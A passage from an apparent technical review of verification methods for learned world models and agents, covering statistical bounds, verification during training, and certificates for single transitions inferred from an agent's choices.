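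Defenders of statistical evidence can reply that the chance of a wrong verdict is the easiest difference to remove. By Okamoto's bound, lowering δ from 5% to one in a million takes less than four times as many runs. At that level, a bug in the verification software may well be more likely than an unlucky sample. For a fixed policy and ordinary disturbances, a proof then has little remaining advantage, especially when model error adds several percentage points to either result. This argument is much weaker for hidden triggers and for claims about every starting state, where more runs don't help.

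Delgrange calls training a policy first and verifying it afterwards "conceptually unsatisfactory", because verification has to start again whenever the agent or its environment changes. He proposes that agents learn world models designed for verification from the start. A verifier would run throughout training, reject risky updates and send the agent to collect data where the guarantee is weak. In unfamiliar environments, a language model would write a small world model as a program in PRISM's language. A model checker would test the program and return any counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise it.

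Programs of this kind, unlike DreamerV3, could be small enough to check exhaustively, but they could still leave out the forklifts. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda without experiments, and he acknowledges that generated programs may be inconsistent and that repeated verification can become a bottleneck. He also describes current estimates of abstraction error as conservative, which is consistent with the limits of 13 to 64 in the distillation experiments.

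Peper and colleagues object to proofs that rest on rigid assumptions, such as a fixed limit on perception errors, because those assumptions can fail in a new environment. They also consider replacing real images with learned, photorealistic scene models, but call the soundness of such models an open question. The same question applies to any proof about a video world model.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reject guarantees meant to hold everywhere and propose certifying single transitions instead, such as the login step on which a web task depends. They prove that any suboptimal agent of a certain simple kind does arbitrarily badly, compared with the best possible policy, on some sufficiently long goal. A worst-case guarantee over all goals is therefore uninformative, even if the agent is excellent at everything its users need.

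Their method infers what an agent "believes" about a transition from its choices. The agent repeatedly chooses between two goals, one that requires an action to succeed exactly $r$ times in $n$ attempts and one that requires exactly $r+1$ successes of the same action. The value of $r$ at which its preference switches reveals the success probability that its behaviour implies. For an agent that always chooses optimally, this implied probability is within

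$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)}$$

of the true one, and the limit grows if the agent sometimes chooses badly. To reach the 2023 shield's requirement of 0.003 for a single transition, $n$ would have to be at least 166.

A certificate for one transition is much easier to obtain than one for a whole latent space, and a developer can use it to see which steps of a plan are safe to rely on. But the published algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and issues the certificate only if the agent's choices are consistent with it, so the developer first has to measure that probability in the real environment. The theorem also assumes a finite set of states that the agent fully observes, which excludes the camera images and recurrent states for which exhaustive abstraction was already infeasible.
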